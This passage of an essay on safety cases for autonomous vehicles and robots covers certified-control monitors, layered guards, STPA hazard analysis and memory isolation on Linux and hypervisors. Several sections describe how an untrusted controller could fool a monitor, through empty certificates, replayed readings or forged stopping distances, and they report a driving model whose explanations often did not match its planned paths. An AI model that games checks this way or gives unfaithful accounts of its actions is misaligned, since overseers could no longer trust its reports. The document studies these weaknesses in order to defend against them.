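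The height limit is also slightly too low. Jackson and colleagues claim to exclude obstacles taller than the maximum row spacing plus the maximum deviation from a row's height. The limit should include the deviation twice, because readings in neighbouring rows can deviate in opposite directions. If the rows are 10 centimetres apart and readings can deviate by 2 centimetres, the claimed limit is 12 centimetres. But if the upper row's readings are 2 centimetres too high and the lower row's are 2 centimetres too low, the gap between them is 14 centimetres, and an obstacle 13 centimetres tall would fit.

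The published specification has a more serious gap. The monitor checks that the list of row heights runs from top to bottom, and it checks every row of readings it receives, but it doesn't check that the number of rows matches the number of heights. A certificate that lists only the top and bottom heights and contains no laser readings therefore passes every check. Signatures wouldn't prevent this, since there would be no readings to sign, but comparing the two numbers would.

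Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code meets this specification, and the gaps are not in that proof. They also used Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check the lemma for rows of 3 to 99 readings, and the general proof of the lemma covers longer rows. But neither the Z3 check nor the general proof covers the step from one row to a whole certificate, where the last two gaps are. Such gaps are easy to fix once someone notices them, but they are a reason to verify every step from code to obstacle by machine, which takes much less work now than it did in 2021.

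The certificate also includes the stopping distance, the edges of the lane and the maximum spacings. If an untrusted controller could choose these values, it could set the stopping distance to half a metre, and almost any certificate would pass. The values therefore have to come from the trusted base, which then needs its own measurement of speed and a way to locate the lane.

### Tests on a model car

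Jackson and colleagues built a car at one-tenth scale with a laser scanner, a camera and a Linux computer. It couldn't measure its speed accurately enough, so the monitor always assumed top speed. They dropped confetti-like paper in front of it to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the paper, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough space ahead, which is evidence of tolerance. They then altered the controller so that it discarded readings from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor found the gaps and blocked the action, which is evidence of sensitivity. (The paper attaches these two labels the other way round, contrary to its own definitions.)

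The paper gives no error rates for these tests. Both results follow almost directly from the density check, so the tests mainly show that the method can work with real laser readings.

The LiDAR monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, a ratio of nearly 70 to 1. That ratio slightly overstates the method's advantage, because 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. The other 98 were written to generate certificates. But this controller used no machine learning, and the gap would be far wider for one that did.

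Some of the reduction came from moving work from the trusted monitor to the untrusted controller. In the first version, the monitor sorted the readings and worked out the height range of each row. In the second, the controller does this and the monitor checks the result, so the trusted base no longer includes Python's sorting function. The hand proof covers the second version, but the car ran the first. Moving the work may also have created the empty-certificate gap, since the first version had no separate list of heights.

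### What stays in the trusted base

The base still contains the sensors, the actuators, and the low-level control that turns commands into steering and braking. In the prototype, it also included Linux and the Python interpreter. Jackson and colleagues expect a production monitor to use a language better suited to verification, such as a safe subset of C.

They didn't implement signatures for the laser readings, so the argument against a malicious or badly broken controller applies to their design, not to the car they tested. They measured that signing and checking 100 readings would take 1.4 milliseconds with a secret shared between scanner and monitor, and about half a second with RSA, a common public-key method. Signing time is therefore probably not an obstacle if they use a shared secret.

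A separate test used signed camera images and four malicious controllers. One proposed false lane lines, one altered the image or its timestamp, one sent old images and one sent nothing. The monitor detected all four. It accepted only images less than 0.8 seconds old and triggered a stop if no certificate arrived for 0.8 seconds. A car at 30 metres a second covers 24 metres in that time, so the stopping distance has to allow for it. The laser certificate would need timestamps too, or a controller could combine genuine readings from before and after an obstacle appeared.

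Jackson and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which the monitor has its own sensor and uses the certificate to determine where to look. The controller could not then forge the readings, but the monitor would need a driver for the extra sensor.

### Thin posts and paper bags

A valid certificate excludes only obstacles that exceed both a minimum width and a minimum height, so a tall, thin pole could still be in the way, whether upright or leaning. Thin horizontal obstacles are harder still to rule out, because the scanner's rows are at fixed angles. Rows 2 degrees apart are 1.4 metres apart at a distance of 40 metres, and the controller can't add more in between. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it treats both as reasons to stop.

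Jackson and colleagues reply that such limits weaken the safety property without making it less credible. The monitor still guarantees what it checks, and a designer who wants to rule out thinner objects can require denser readings. This is a fair defence, since a plainly stated weak guarantee is better than a strong one that nobody can support. But the safety case has to show that the car doesn't hit people. A credible claim about large obstacles isn't enough, so someone still has to decide how thin a dangerous object can be.

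Denser readings don't remove the limit that Wan and colleagues proved for all monitors. The laser can pass through a clean glass door and return a genuine, signed reading from the room behind it.

### Lane lines, whole scenes and railway signs

Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane lines. The controller sends a signed camera image and two curves that give its estimate of the lane's edges. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses standard image processing to check for bright lines or edges along them. They tested this on recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that finds lanes with a neural network. The monitor caught several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. The monitor also failed to confirm real lanes when traffic hid the lines or the paint had faded.

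They consider this certificate inherently less trustworthy than the laser one, because a lane line is a social convention and other things, such as sunlight on a concrete barrier, can look like one in an image. They therefore added laser readings to show that the supposed lines lie on the ground. The monitor then rejected a line of tape on a raised platform, even though the tape looked normal in the camera image. But the controller supplied the position of the ground without evidence, so the software that found the ground was still in the trusted base.

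Guajardo and colleagues, from the same group, extended the laser certificate to whole scenes with moving objects. The controller groups the readings into objects and gives each a velocity, and the monitor checks that each group is contiguous, moves as one and stays outside the stopping distance. In a simulation based on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the monitor found that a crossing bicycle was too close. The controller had already identified the bicycle as an object, so the result provides evidence about the distance check but little evidence about recovery from a perception error. The checks don't account for sensor noise, and a solid object at a sharp angle to the scanner can fail the density test.

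The largest test was on railway signs. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, used a neural network to find three shunting signs, one that means stop and two that let the train pass. All three show a pair of semicircles and differ only in the angle. The network sends the monitor the image and the sign's location and type, and the monitor looks for two similar shapes at the right angle. On 28,283 generated images, three versions of the network made between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections each. The monitor let through two false detections from one version, three from another and none from the third, and each check took about 0.7 milliseconds.

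The monitor also rejected 10 to 15% of the correct detections. A wrong rejection delays a train that needs a certified "track free" sign before it moves, but it could cause a crash if the train stops only for a certified stop sign. Certificates therefore suit evidence that permits a dangerous action. They don't help when the network never reports a stop sign, a problem that Roßbach and Leuschel leave to other measures. The researchers had not yet verified the monitor's code. They made the test images by pasting altered copies of a few signs onto pictures of railways, so the results on real track could well be worse.

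### When the controller is one large network

Certified control assumes that a controller's decision has a justification that a simple program can check, but some correct answers don't seem to have one. For example, a list pairing up the points of two networks of points and lines can quickly prove that they have the same structure, but there may be no comparably short proof that two networks have different structures. Jackson and colleagues note that randomised checks can sometimes help here.

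They consider the assumption their most fundamental and contrast it with end-to-end learning, in which one neural network connects the sensors to the controls. In 2021 they could treat this as an exciting but dangerous alternative, but by 2026 the industry was moving towards it. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the public evidence for the safety of such systems is still mostly benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

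Some end-to-end models do give reasons. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia model that takes in video and produces a planned path and a sentence explaining it. The study examined 150 of these pairs from simulated drives. Fifty of the explanations were unreliable, and 43 of those cited something the scene didn't support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

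A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, but these explanations are poor certificates. A laser reading is evidence because a beam had to travel to produce it, whereas a network can write "the gap is clear" whether or not there is a gap. To check that sentence, the monitor would need the perception software that certified control was supposed to leave out. The best of Yu and colleagues' automated monitors compared explanation and path using a detailed map and a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and nobody could formally verify such a monitor. Even after people had removed the unreliable explanations, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones.

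However, the certificate only has to show that the action is safe. It doesn't have to contain the network's real reasons or come from the network at all. A second untrusted program could take whatever path the network proposes and search the laser readings for a certificate that supports it. The controller would then not have to be able to explain its own choices, a requirement that seems stronger than the method needs.

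Some recent designs for other machines separate the proposer from the evidence in this way. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves that a robot never takes an irreversible step on a false precondition, even if its learned planner is wrong, because only physical measurements can update the record that the checks use. The sensors and the evidence thresholds still have to be qualified. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that click buttons and send emails. Separate verifiers certify facts such as whether a recipient is trusted, and a gate allows the action, blocks it or requests confirmation. Those verifiers become part of the trusted base.

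However, the second program may not find a certificate in time, even for a good action. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, measured this for robots that must pass through tight indoor spaces and stop within 5 centimetres of a target. They gave routes from other planners to a program that tried to turn them into certified motions. In the best case, the outside planner found routes for 119 of 139 tasks, but the program could certify only 13. Their own planner, which looks for certifiable motions from the start, certified 61 within 15 seconds. An uncertified route isn't necessarily unsafe, and a car might do much better because an open road leaves more room than a doorway. But the result suggests that adding a certificate after the fact could make a vehicle stop often. The third section after this one covers the harm that needless stops can do.

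Zheng and colleagues also assume that the robot's map marks at least all the occupied space. Their checker verifies the motion against that map but does not check the map itself. For a car, perception software would produce the map, so the safety case would have to trust that software again unless the map came with evidence of its own.

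## The case against resting the argument on one trusted base

Cars are a problem for every design described so far, because it is hard to keep learned perception out of a car's trusted base. Some engineers conclude that a safety case for a car needs several layers of protection, with learned components in some of them. Others object to the trusted base because accidents also happen when every part works as specified, and an argument about which parts can fail will not cover those accidents.

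### Two perspectives on learned components

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes two ways to build a safety case around a learned component. In the dependability perspective, the case relies on parts that engineers understand almost completely, and as little as possible on the learned component. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers argue that the learned component itself behaves well, using evidence about its training, testing and internal safeguards. A safety case can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much it relies on the learned component.

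In their report, revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability approach. Testing alone can't support claims of very low failure rates, so engineers also have to understand why a system works. They can explain why a braking program works, but they can't yet explain a neural network in enough detail.

### When the guard needs perception

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an autonomous system into a perception part and an action part. The perception part builds a local model of the road, the obstacles and the other road users nearby, and the action part uses that model to decide what to do. Conventional software can usually check a proposed action against the local model, for example by working out whether the car can stop before it reaches the lorry ahead. But if the perception part has missed the lorry, an action that makes the car hit it will still pass the check.

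They call a monitor a "guard", and a system "assuredly guarded" if engineers can assure its guards and no guard depends on machine learning. The quarry drone can meet this standard, but a car whose guard has to recognise pedestrians and traffic signs generally can't. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what the machine has to do. A shuttle bus with its own isolated track, for instance, doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

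A car could also have a simple guard that brakes for anything close ahead, as automatic emergency braking does. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could assure such a guard but doubt that it would cover enough hazards. They cite US data in which 5.9 million crashes by human drivers fall into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. San Francisco has also reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews, often because of where the cars stopped rather than what they hit.

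A simple guard also constrains the software it guards. If the best manoeuvre is safe but would trigger the emergency brakes, the main software has to choose a worse one. Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposing view, that there may be countless ways to get into an emergency but only a few responses at the last second, mainly braking and swerving. A set of simple guards might therefore be enough, if engineers could show that it always chose the right response.

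### The argument for assuring the learned part

The best argument for the trustworthiness perspective applies when the guard needs a neural network to detect pedestrians. The car's safety then depends on that network whether or not the safety case contains evidence about it, so imperfect evidence is better than none. A network may also detect danger earlier than a simple guard, which lets the car slow gently instead of braking hard.

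Supporters propose adapting the usual engineering process. Engineers identify the hazards, write requirements for perception, collect training data that covers them, and check the trained network against the requirements. The University of York's AMLAS method organises this work. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes it as a six-stage iterative process with standard pieces of argument for the safety case. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and Habli, 2024), also from York, treats assuring learned components as a complement to established safety methods.

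Bloomfield and Rushby consider this good practice but don't think it can support a strong claim yet. An imperceptible change to an image can completely alter a network's answer. Methods that guarantee resistance to such changes had worked only on relatively simple systems, not on a car's object detector. Even such a guarantee would cover the wrong property, because a network that always reports an empty road is perfectly resistant to small changes but misses every cyclist.

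Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) take a position between the two in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They want assurance for AI-based systems to be comparable to that for conventional systems, and they propose extending conventional methods to achieve this. They claim only that these extensions, used together, may narrow the gap.

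### Layers that end in a conventional guard

Bloomfield and Rushby's own solution is defence in depth, in which each layer protects against failures in the one before it. They take nuclear power as their model. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant approaches the limits of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps the plant running. If that isn't enough, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The claim that the plant meets its safety target rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the need for shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

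A car could have the same three layers. If the main software classifies a box in the road as cardboard, it prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard detects only an unidentified obstacle and brakes hard at the last moment. A middle layer, which also uses machine learning but handles only safety, could detect the box as an unidentified obstacle earlier and change lanes. If the middle layer misses the box, the emergency guard still brakes. The safety case therefore needs only modest confidence in the middle layer, enough to claim that it keeps emergency braking tolerably rare.

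Layers help less if they all fail in the same situations. Diversity means building them with different sensors, networks or training data, so that shared failures are less likely. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish that the layers fail independently, so engineers can't just multiply their failure probabilities. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and every network may get them wrong.

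The layers also need to differ where a shared error would defeat both. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of rules for safe distances, checks actions against the same local model that the main software uses, so if a pedestrian is missing from that model, neither layer will react. The safety layer could have its own perception software, which could be simpler because it could put a generous safety margin around every object without having to distinguish a cyclist from a pushchair. But the two local models will sometimes disagree, and handling the disagreements without false alarms is hard.

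Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to have several perception systems maintain one local model by prediction. The car uses the model to predict what its sensors will report next, and a large error triggers a slower, more thorough check. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, the car might infer from this check that an undetected white lorry is hiding it, and can then drive more cautiously. They expect this design to justify only modest confidence.

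They compare eight arrangements in all. These six show what each layer contributes:

| Added to learned perception and planning | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| A conventional backup guard | Yes, for the hazards that the guard covers |
| An action guard that uses the learned local model | No |
| The same action guard and a conventional backup guard | Yes, and the backup should have to act less often |
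| An action guard, with diverse perception systems that build one local model | Weakly |
| The same action guard and diverse perception, with a conventional backup guard | Yes, with some assurance that the backup will rarely have to act |

Every "yes" in the table depends on the conventional backup. Bloomfield and Rushby are therefore closer to the supporters of a single trusted base than they may seem. Their backup guard is a trusted base, and it has to meet the same five conditions as the delivery robot's monitor. Unlike those supporters, Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence about the layers above it.

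Some of that evidence can come from cars in service. Engineers can have each car record when it breaks a minor rule, such as keeping a metre away from pedestrians. If one car does this often, it may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet does, part of the design or the safety case is probably wrong.

People often call protections of this kind "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a longer paper on guardrails, suggests that the concept may be too simplistic and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. The table supports this view because people might call both the action guard and the backup guard guardrails, but only the backup guard can support a strong claim.

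### Guards for small operating domains

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the range of conditions in which a system must operate, such as motorways in daylight. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing it into "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple guard. In traffic, the guard could use forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras and conventional image processing to look farther ahead, and slow the car. Each guard should cause fewer false alarms and intervene less abruptly than one that must work everywhere.

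Micro-ODDs replace one sufficiency claim that is probably too broad to support with several narrower ones. They also add a claim that the detector correctly recognises the current micro-ODD and selects the right guard. Suppose the traffic guard detects obstacles up to 40 metres away, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the car needs about 8 metres to stop. If the detector wrongly keeps this guard selected at 30 metres per second, the car needs about 62 metres, so it hits a stationary lorry first detected at 40 metres even though the guard works as specified.

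The detector therefore belongs in the trusted base. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough that engineers might manage it without machine learning, or with learned components that they can credibly trust. This is plausible for distinguishing a motorway from a city street, since a map would help, but less plausible for detecting fog or roadworks that put oncoming traffic on the same carriageway. Micro-ODDs are a proposal, and Bloomfield and Rushby report no tests of them.

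### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, who had helped find the traffic-light fault by fault-tree analysis, later came to think that engineers needed a different account of how accidents happen. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argued that new technology was changing the causes of accidents, and based her model on systems theory.

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components, works out how each can fail, and combines the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that this works if components behave the same way together as they do separately and don't affect each other through feedback loops. These assumptions often don't hold for systems with a lot of software, so an accident can come from an interaction between components that all meet their requirements.

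One of their examples comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device worked as designed, so it disabled the cars parked on the ferries when the ferries moved, and the ferries couldn't unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions in advance. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and keeps a "process model", which is its information about the state of the process. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

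- The controller doesn't give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Analysts look for situations in which each of these would lead to a hazard, and then work backwards to possible causes.

The handbook applies this to the automatic brakes of an airliner. The controller's command is "brake", and the process is the turning of the wheels. The feedback includes wheel speed and signals from switches that detect weight on the wheels. The process model records whether the aircraft is flying, rolling or stationary.

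One hazard is that the aircraft doesn't slow down enough after landing. This happens if the controller doesn't brake while the aircraft is rolling. The controller might not brake if its process model shows the aircraft as already stationary, which could happen if the measured wheel speed is zero. The same control unit has an anti-skid function that pulses the brakes when the wheels skid, and during these pulses the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the aircraft is still moving.

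A component-failure analysis would list a broken speed sensor, a stuck valve and a loss of power, but it would probably miss this scenario because no component is broken. The sensor accurately reports that a wheel has stopped turning, the anti-skid function responds to a skid, and the automatic brake follows a rule that a stationary aircraft needs no braking. The mistake is in the rule, which treats a stationary wheel as evidence of a stationary aircraft. A proof that the controller follows this rule would still be valid even if the aircraft ran off the runway. An inertial sensor, which measures the aircraft's own motion, could help to distinguish a skidding aircraft from a stationary one.

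On a wet runway, an aircraft's wheels may slide over the water and turn too slowly for the controller to detect the landing, so it doesn't brake. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives a spacecraft example in which the computer disabled the thrusters before landing, although the software worked as designed.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in the comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more. A safety case would need better evidence, because Leveson developed the method and the handbook deliberately omits references to individual studies. Leveson and Thomas also call the list of four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but this applies only to the types and not to their causes, so an analyst could still fail to think of the anti-skid pulses.

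### Where to draw the boundary

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include in the system everything its designers have some control over. For the delivery robot, this would include the planner, the choice of routes, and the procedure for rescuing a stuck robot. The exclusion argument leaves out all three.

Suppose the robot stops on a dropped kerb, in front of a woman in a wheelchair who is trying to get off the road. The monitor keeps the brakes on because she is less than 1.5 metres away, so she can't get past and has to stay in the traffic. The robot hasn't driven into anyone, so the top claim of its safety case is true. An STPA analyst could find this hazard by considering when braking is dangerous, but an engineer who considers only collisions would probably miss it. The ethical argument at the top of Habli and colleagues' safety case might also reveal it, because that argument covers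 who bears the risks.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that failures often result from drawing the boundary too narrowly. They expect AI to make this more common, because systems that use language and take over human tasks become more deeply involved in society. They still focus on component failures because they consider learned components unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure in their own right.

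Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard or loosen the connections between parts, so that trouble in one doesn't quickly affect the others. Air traffic control does this by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a controller's mistake. A delivery robot that is too light and slow to hurt anyone would need much less protection from a monitor.

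STPA also treats safeguards differently than an exclusion argument does. If the automatic brakes don't engage, the pilots can brake manually, but Leveson and Thomas still list the missing brake command as an unsafe action because they plan for the worst case, in which the safeguard fails or isn't sufficient. In an exclusion argument, the planner's unsafe commands need no further analysis once the engineers have shown that the monitor stops them.

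### The defenders' reply

Winther and Fredriksen think engineers can often avoid having to show that the AI itself is safe. If a conventional safety layer prevents the harm, a fault in the AI only triggers that layer. They class such a fault as a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem.

The argument starts with a plant that has a control system and an independent safety function. The owner adds an AI controller and a monitor that returns control to the old system if the AI performs badly. The owner then only has to show that neither addition affects the safety function. The AI can keep learning while it runs the plant, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI works.

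Without an independent safety function, the monitor and the old controller must together keep the system safe. Winther and Fredriksen require much the same claims in this case as for Simplex, including that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

This reply is convincing for a plant with a well-established shutdown system but weaker for cars. Winther and Fredriksen suggest keeping cars in lane with a cable under the road surface, which would mean rebuilding the roads. They also suggest avoiding collisions by applying simple rules to radar or laser readings, but Jackson and colleagues' example of snow shows how difficult that can be.

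Reliability and safety are also harder to separate than proponents of a single trusted base suggest. Suppose a shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 emergencies. With one emergency a year, it fails on average once in 1,000 years. If a new AI controller causes 50 emergencies a year, the shutdown system fails on average once in 20 years. The AI hasn't interfered with the shutdown system, but it has made an accident 50 times as likely. The monitor is supposed to prevent this, so the safety case needs evidence about the monitor as well as the shutdown system.

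Defenders of a single trusted base have a better answer to the argument for layers, which is that adding a layer doesn't remove the need to explain why the layers won't all fail together. At some point, the safety case needs a part whose failure engineers can reason about directly. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, which is why their last layer is a conventional guard.

Leveson's objection also has a good answer. Proving that the robot never drives into a stationary person is worthwhile even if the robot can still block a ramp, because the proof rules out that collision whatever goes wrong in the planner. Dulac and colleagues themselves point out that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink. But the proof doesn't show that blocked ramps are rare or harmless, so a manufacturer who wants to call the whole robot safe still has to look for such hazards.

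### What each side would do after an update

Everyone in this debate can accept the monitor's proof, but they disagree about what else the safety case needs. The disagreement becomes clear if the manufacturer retrains the robot's planner.

A supporter of the single trusted base would say that the claim about stationary people needs no new evidence, as long as the update leaves the monitor and its isolation unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach also keeps that claim, but the manufacturer needs evidence that the new planner doesn't make the monitor brake too often. From the trustworthiness perspective, the manufacturer must reassess the planner, because the safety case relies on the planner behaving well. Under STPA, the analysts must check whether the new planner's commands create hazards in the wider system. For example, if the planner now tends to wait on dropped kerbs, they need to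 discover this before the robot goes back onto the pavement.

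## Does isolation hold on shared hardware?

A new planner can break the monitor's isolation even if the monitor is unchanged. If the retrained network reads more data from memory, a monitor on the same chip may wait longer for its own reads, and a delay of only 0.1 seconds made the delivery robot hit its obstacle. Anything the two programs share is a possible path for interference. The main paths are memory that privileged code can write, devices that write to memory by themselves, caches and memory chips shared by processor cores, graphics processors, and power and cooling supplies.

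### Why Linux kernel code can overwrite safety data

Linux is attractive for robots and cars because it has drivers for so many devices, but it is poorly suited to an exclusion argument. A processor's memory management unit translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations by following page tables, which the operating system writes. Each entry covers one page of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, and records whether the program may write there. Every Linux process has its own page table, so a faulty program can't normally reach another program's memory. But the kernel's threads all share one memory map, which covers almost all of the machine's memory, including the pages that belong to processes.

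Any code in the Linux kernel can write to almost any memory. *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System*, an analysis from ELISA, an open-source project on Linux in safety applications, notes that this includes a process's program code and constants. Linux makes them read-only in the process's own page table, but they remain writable through the kernel's mapping of the same pages.

Suppose the delivery robot's monitor is a Linux process that keeps its 1.5-metre braking distance in a read-only page of memory. The kernel gave the monitor that page after the robot's Wi-Fi driver freed it, but a bug makes the driver write to the old address again. The write changes the braking distance to 0.5 metres without triggering an alarm, and the robot brakes too late to avoid the next person in its path.

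A stray write can also damage the monitor's data indirectly. The kernel keeps a record of which memory pages are free. If a stray write marks one of the monitor's pages as free, the kernel will give that page to another program, which then overwrites the monitor's data while working as intended. A check at start-up can't rule this out, because a stray write can corrupt the record at any time afterwards.

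ELISA is sceptical of most software remedies. The kernel protects itself with page tables that kernel code can overwrite. SELinux restricts what programs may do, and cgroups limit how much of the machine they may use, but both are large pieces of kernel code. They run whenever an untrusted program opens a file or asks for memory, so a busier program causes more unqualified code to run in the kernel.

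Testing can miss memory errors that become dangerous later. A driver might overrun its buffer by a few bytes and hit only unused padding, so every test passes. If someone then adds another driver, the memory layout can change and the same overrun can hit live data. ELISA concludes that only hardware can enforce a real boundary. It makes one exception for code that provably stops running before the safety function starts, but someone must still check that this code left no damage behind.

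Engineers could in principle qualify the Linux kernel to the standard of the safety function. NVIDIA (2025) estimated that qualifying the 5% of the kernel that a product might use, about 1.8 million lines, would take 1,226 engineers one year and cost about $300 million, at 1,500 lines per engineer per year. AI has probably reduced that cost, but the xv6 kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified with AI agents has fewer than 7,000 lines. Linux also receives about 78,000 changes a year, and any of them may invalidate earlier evidence.

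### Devices that write to memory by themselves

A network card, camera or disk controller can usually copy data straight into memory through direct memory access (DMA). These writes don't pass through the processor's memory management unit, so its page tables can't stop them. If a driver gives the card a wrong address, the card overwrites whatever is there. ELISA considers such an overwrite practically impossible to detect without hardware support or redundancy.

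The usual protection is an IOMMU, a second memory management unit that gives each device its own page tables. It blocks a device from writing to the monitor's memory even if the driver requests the write. But if Linux controls these tables, a kernel bug can give the network card access to all memory, so the trusted base has to control them instead. The tables also have no effect until the IOMMU is switched on, so memory is unprotected from devices for part of startup.

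An IOMMU doesn't help when trusted and untrusted software share the device itself. The robot's range sensor might be on the same data bus as its battery gauge. A faulty driver for the gauge could then change the sensor's settings or keep the bus busy. If readings should arrive regularly, the monitor can detect a missing one with a timeout. ELISA warns that an unscheduled event, such as a device asking for attention, could go missing without anyone noticing. Giving the range sensor its own bus avoids both problems.

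### Protected regions inside the Linux kernel

NVIDIA proposes hardware boundaries inside the kernel. *NVIDIA Linux For Safety* (Stoppa, 2026) describes several "contexts", which are different memory maps of the same kernel. Code in any context can read everything but can write only to its own context or a lower one. Ordinary Linux runs in the lowest context. If the Wi-Fi driver runs there and the monitor's data belongs to a higher context, a stray write from the driver to that data causes a hardware fault, and the stored braking distance stays at 1.5 metres.

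Any function that can alter safety data needs qualifying, so a thread enters a higher context only when it has to. In Stoppa's example, a safety-related driver prints a log message using ordinary Linux code. A compiler plugin adds instructions that switch the thread to the lowest context before it prints and switch it back afterwards, so a bug in the printing code can't reach the safety data. Similarly, unqualified Linux code still selects which memory to hand out, but a small qualified monitor checks each selection before the thread receives the memory.

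This lets a manufacturer keep up with new versions of Linux and qualify only selected parts, but it leaves gaps. ELISA notes that kernel code can write to most of the processor registers at its own privilege level, including those that select a memory map. A stray pointer is unlikely to change them, but hostile kernel code could do so deliberately. NVIDIA lists a layer of hypervisor protection among its mechanisms, presumably for reasons like this. Without that layer, the contexts support a claim about accidental writes but not the stronger claim that Linux is harmless however badly it fails.

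The other gap is timing, because kernel code can corrupt the scheduler's data or switch off interrupts. NVIDIA detects this with watchdogs, which are timers that trigger a response unless software keeps resetting them. Stoppa warns that the thread that resets the watchdog may keep running while the safety process gets no processor time. He therefore wants a chain of monitors that ends in a hardware watchdog that no software fault can interfere with.

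The German certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed the concept and found that it could in principle meet ASIL B, which is two levels below the strictest. NVIDIA had not yet done the analyses needed to show that its monitors were complete. In June 2026 Stoppa was still presenting the mechanisms as demonstrators.

### Moving the monitor out of Linux

The monitor can instead run on a separate processor, as in System-Level Simplex. Stoppa objects that messages between Linux and an outside monitor take time, that the monitor tends to end up replacing parts of the kernel, and that it can't detect failures inside the kernel's fastest code. The delay matters because a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers a metre every 36 milliseconds.

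These are good objections if the safety function itself runs on Linux and the monitor has to check whether Linux is working correctly. They matter little for the delivery robot, whose monitor reads its own range sensor and needs no information about Linux. Moving that monitor is much easier than making Linux safe enough to host it. The case for trying NVIDIA's approach is stronger for a car that needs Linux's camera drivers to detect obstacles.

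A hypervisor can separate Linux from the monitor on one chip by adding a second stage of address translation. Linux's page tables produce what Linux treats as physical addresses, and the hypervisor's tables translate these into real ones. If the hypervisor's tables for Linux leave out the monitor's memory, Linux code can't write to it. *Functional Safety with Xen, Zephyr, and Linux for Avionics, Automotive and Industrial* (Weber and Halder, 2026) describes work towards a safety-certified version of Xen, an open-source hypervisor. Linux would supply the drivers, and Zephyr, a small real-time operating system, would run the safety functions.

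Xen comes with a list of assumptions about the hardware, the start-up software and the guests, which are the operating systems that run on top of it. The chip must have a suitable IOMMU, and the start-up software must stop all DMA devices before Xen takes over, which closes the gap at start-up. No guest may write to certain registers of the interrupt controller, and Linux may suspend, reset or power off the machine only in response to a request from a separate control guest.

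Weber and Halder's last assumption is a problem for an exclusion argument because it requires untrusted software to behave well. If a Linux bug can switch off the computer, it can stop the monitor even though the hypervisor protects the monitor's memory. The designer can prevent Linux from switching off the computer or fit brakes that engage when the computer stops. Such brakes are useful anyway, because Xen itself halts in one of the fault-injection tests, when an emulator simulates a broken interrupt controller.

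### What the seL4 proofs cover

A hypervisor can have bugs of its own. The strongest evidence against such bugs comes from the seL4 kernel, which can also run Linux as a guest. According to *MCS Safety* (Heiser, 2026), seL4's proofs show that its C code implements an abstract model of the kernel. On 32-bit Arm and RISC-V processors, further proofs show that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability. Of these properties, the monitor needs integrity, which means that no program can alter data it has no right to alter. On 64-bit Arm, which many robot computers use, only the first proof applies, so the safety case still depends on the compiler being correct.

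seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the project's own list of assumptions. About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches and address translation properly. Devices with DMA are either absent or well behaved. In practice, the last assumption means that somebody has to verify the drivers for those devices.

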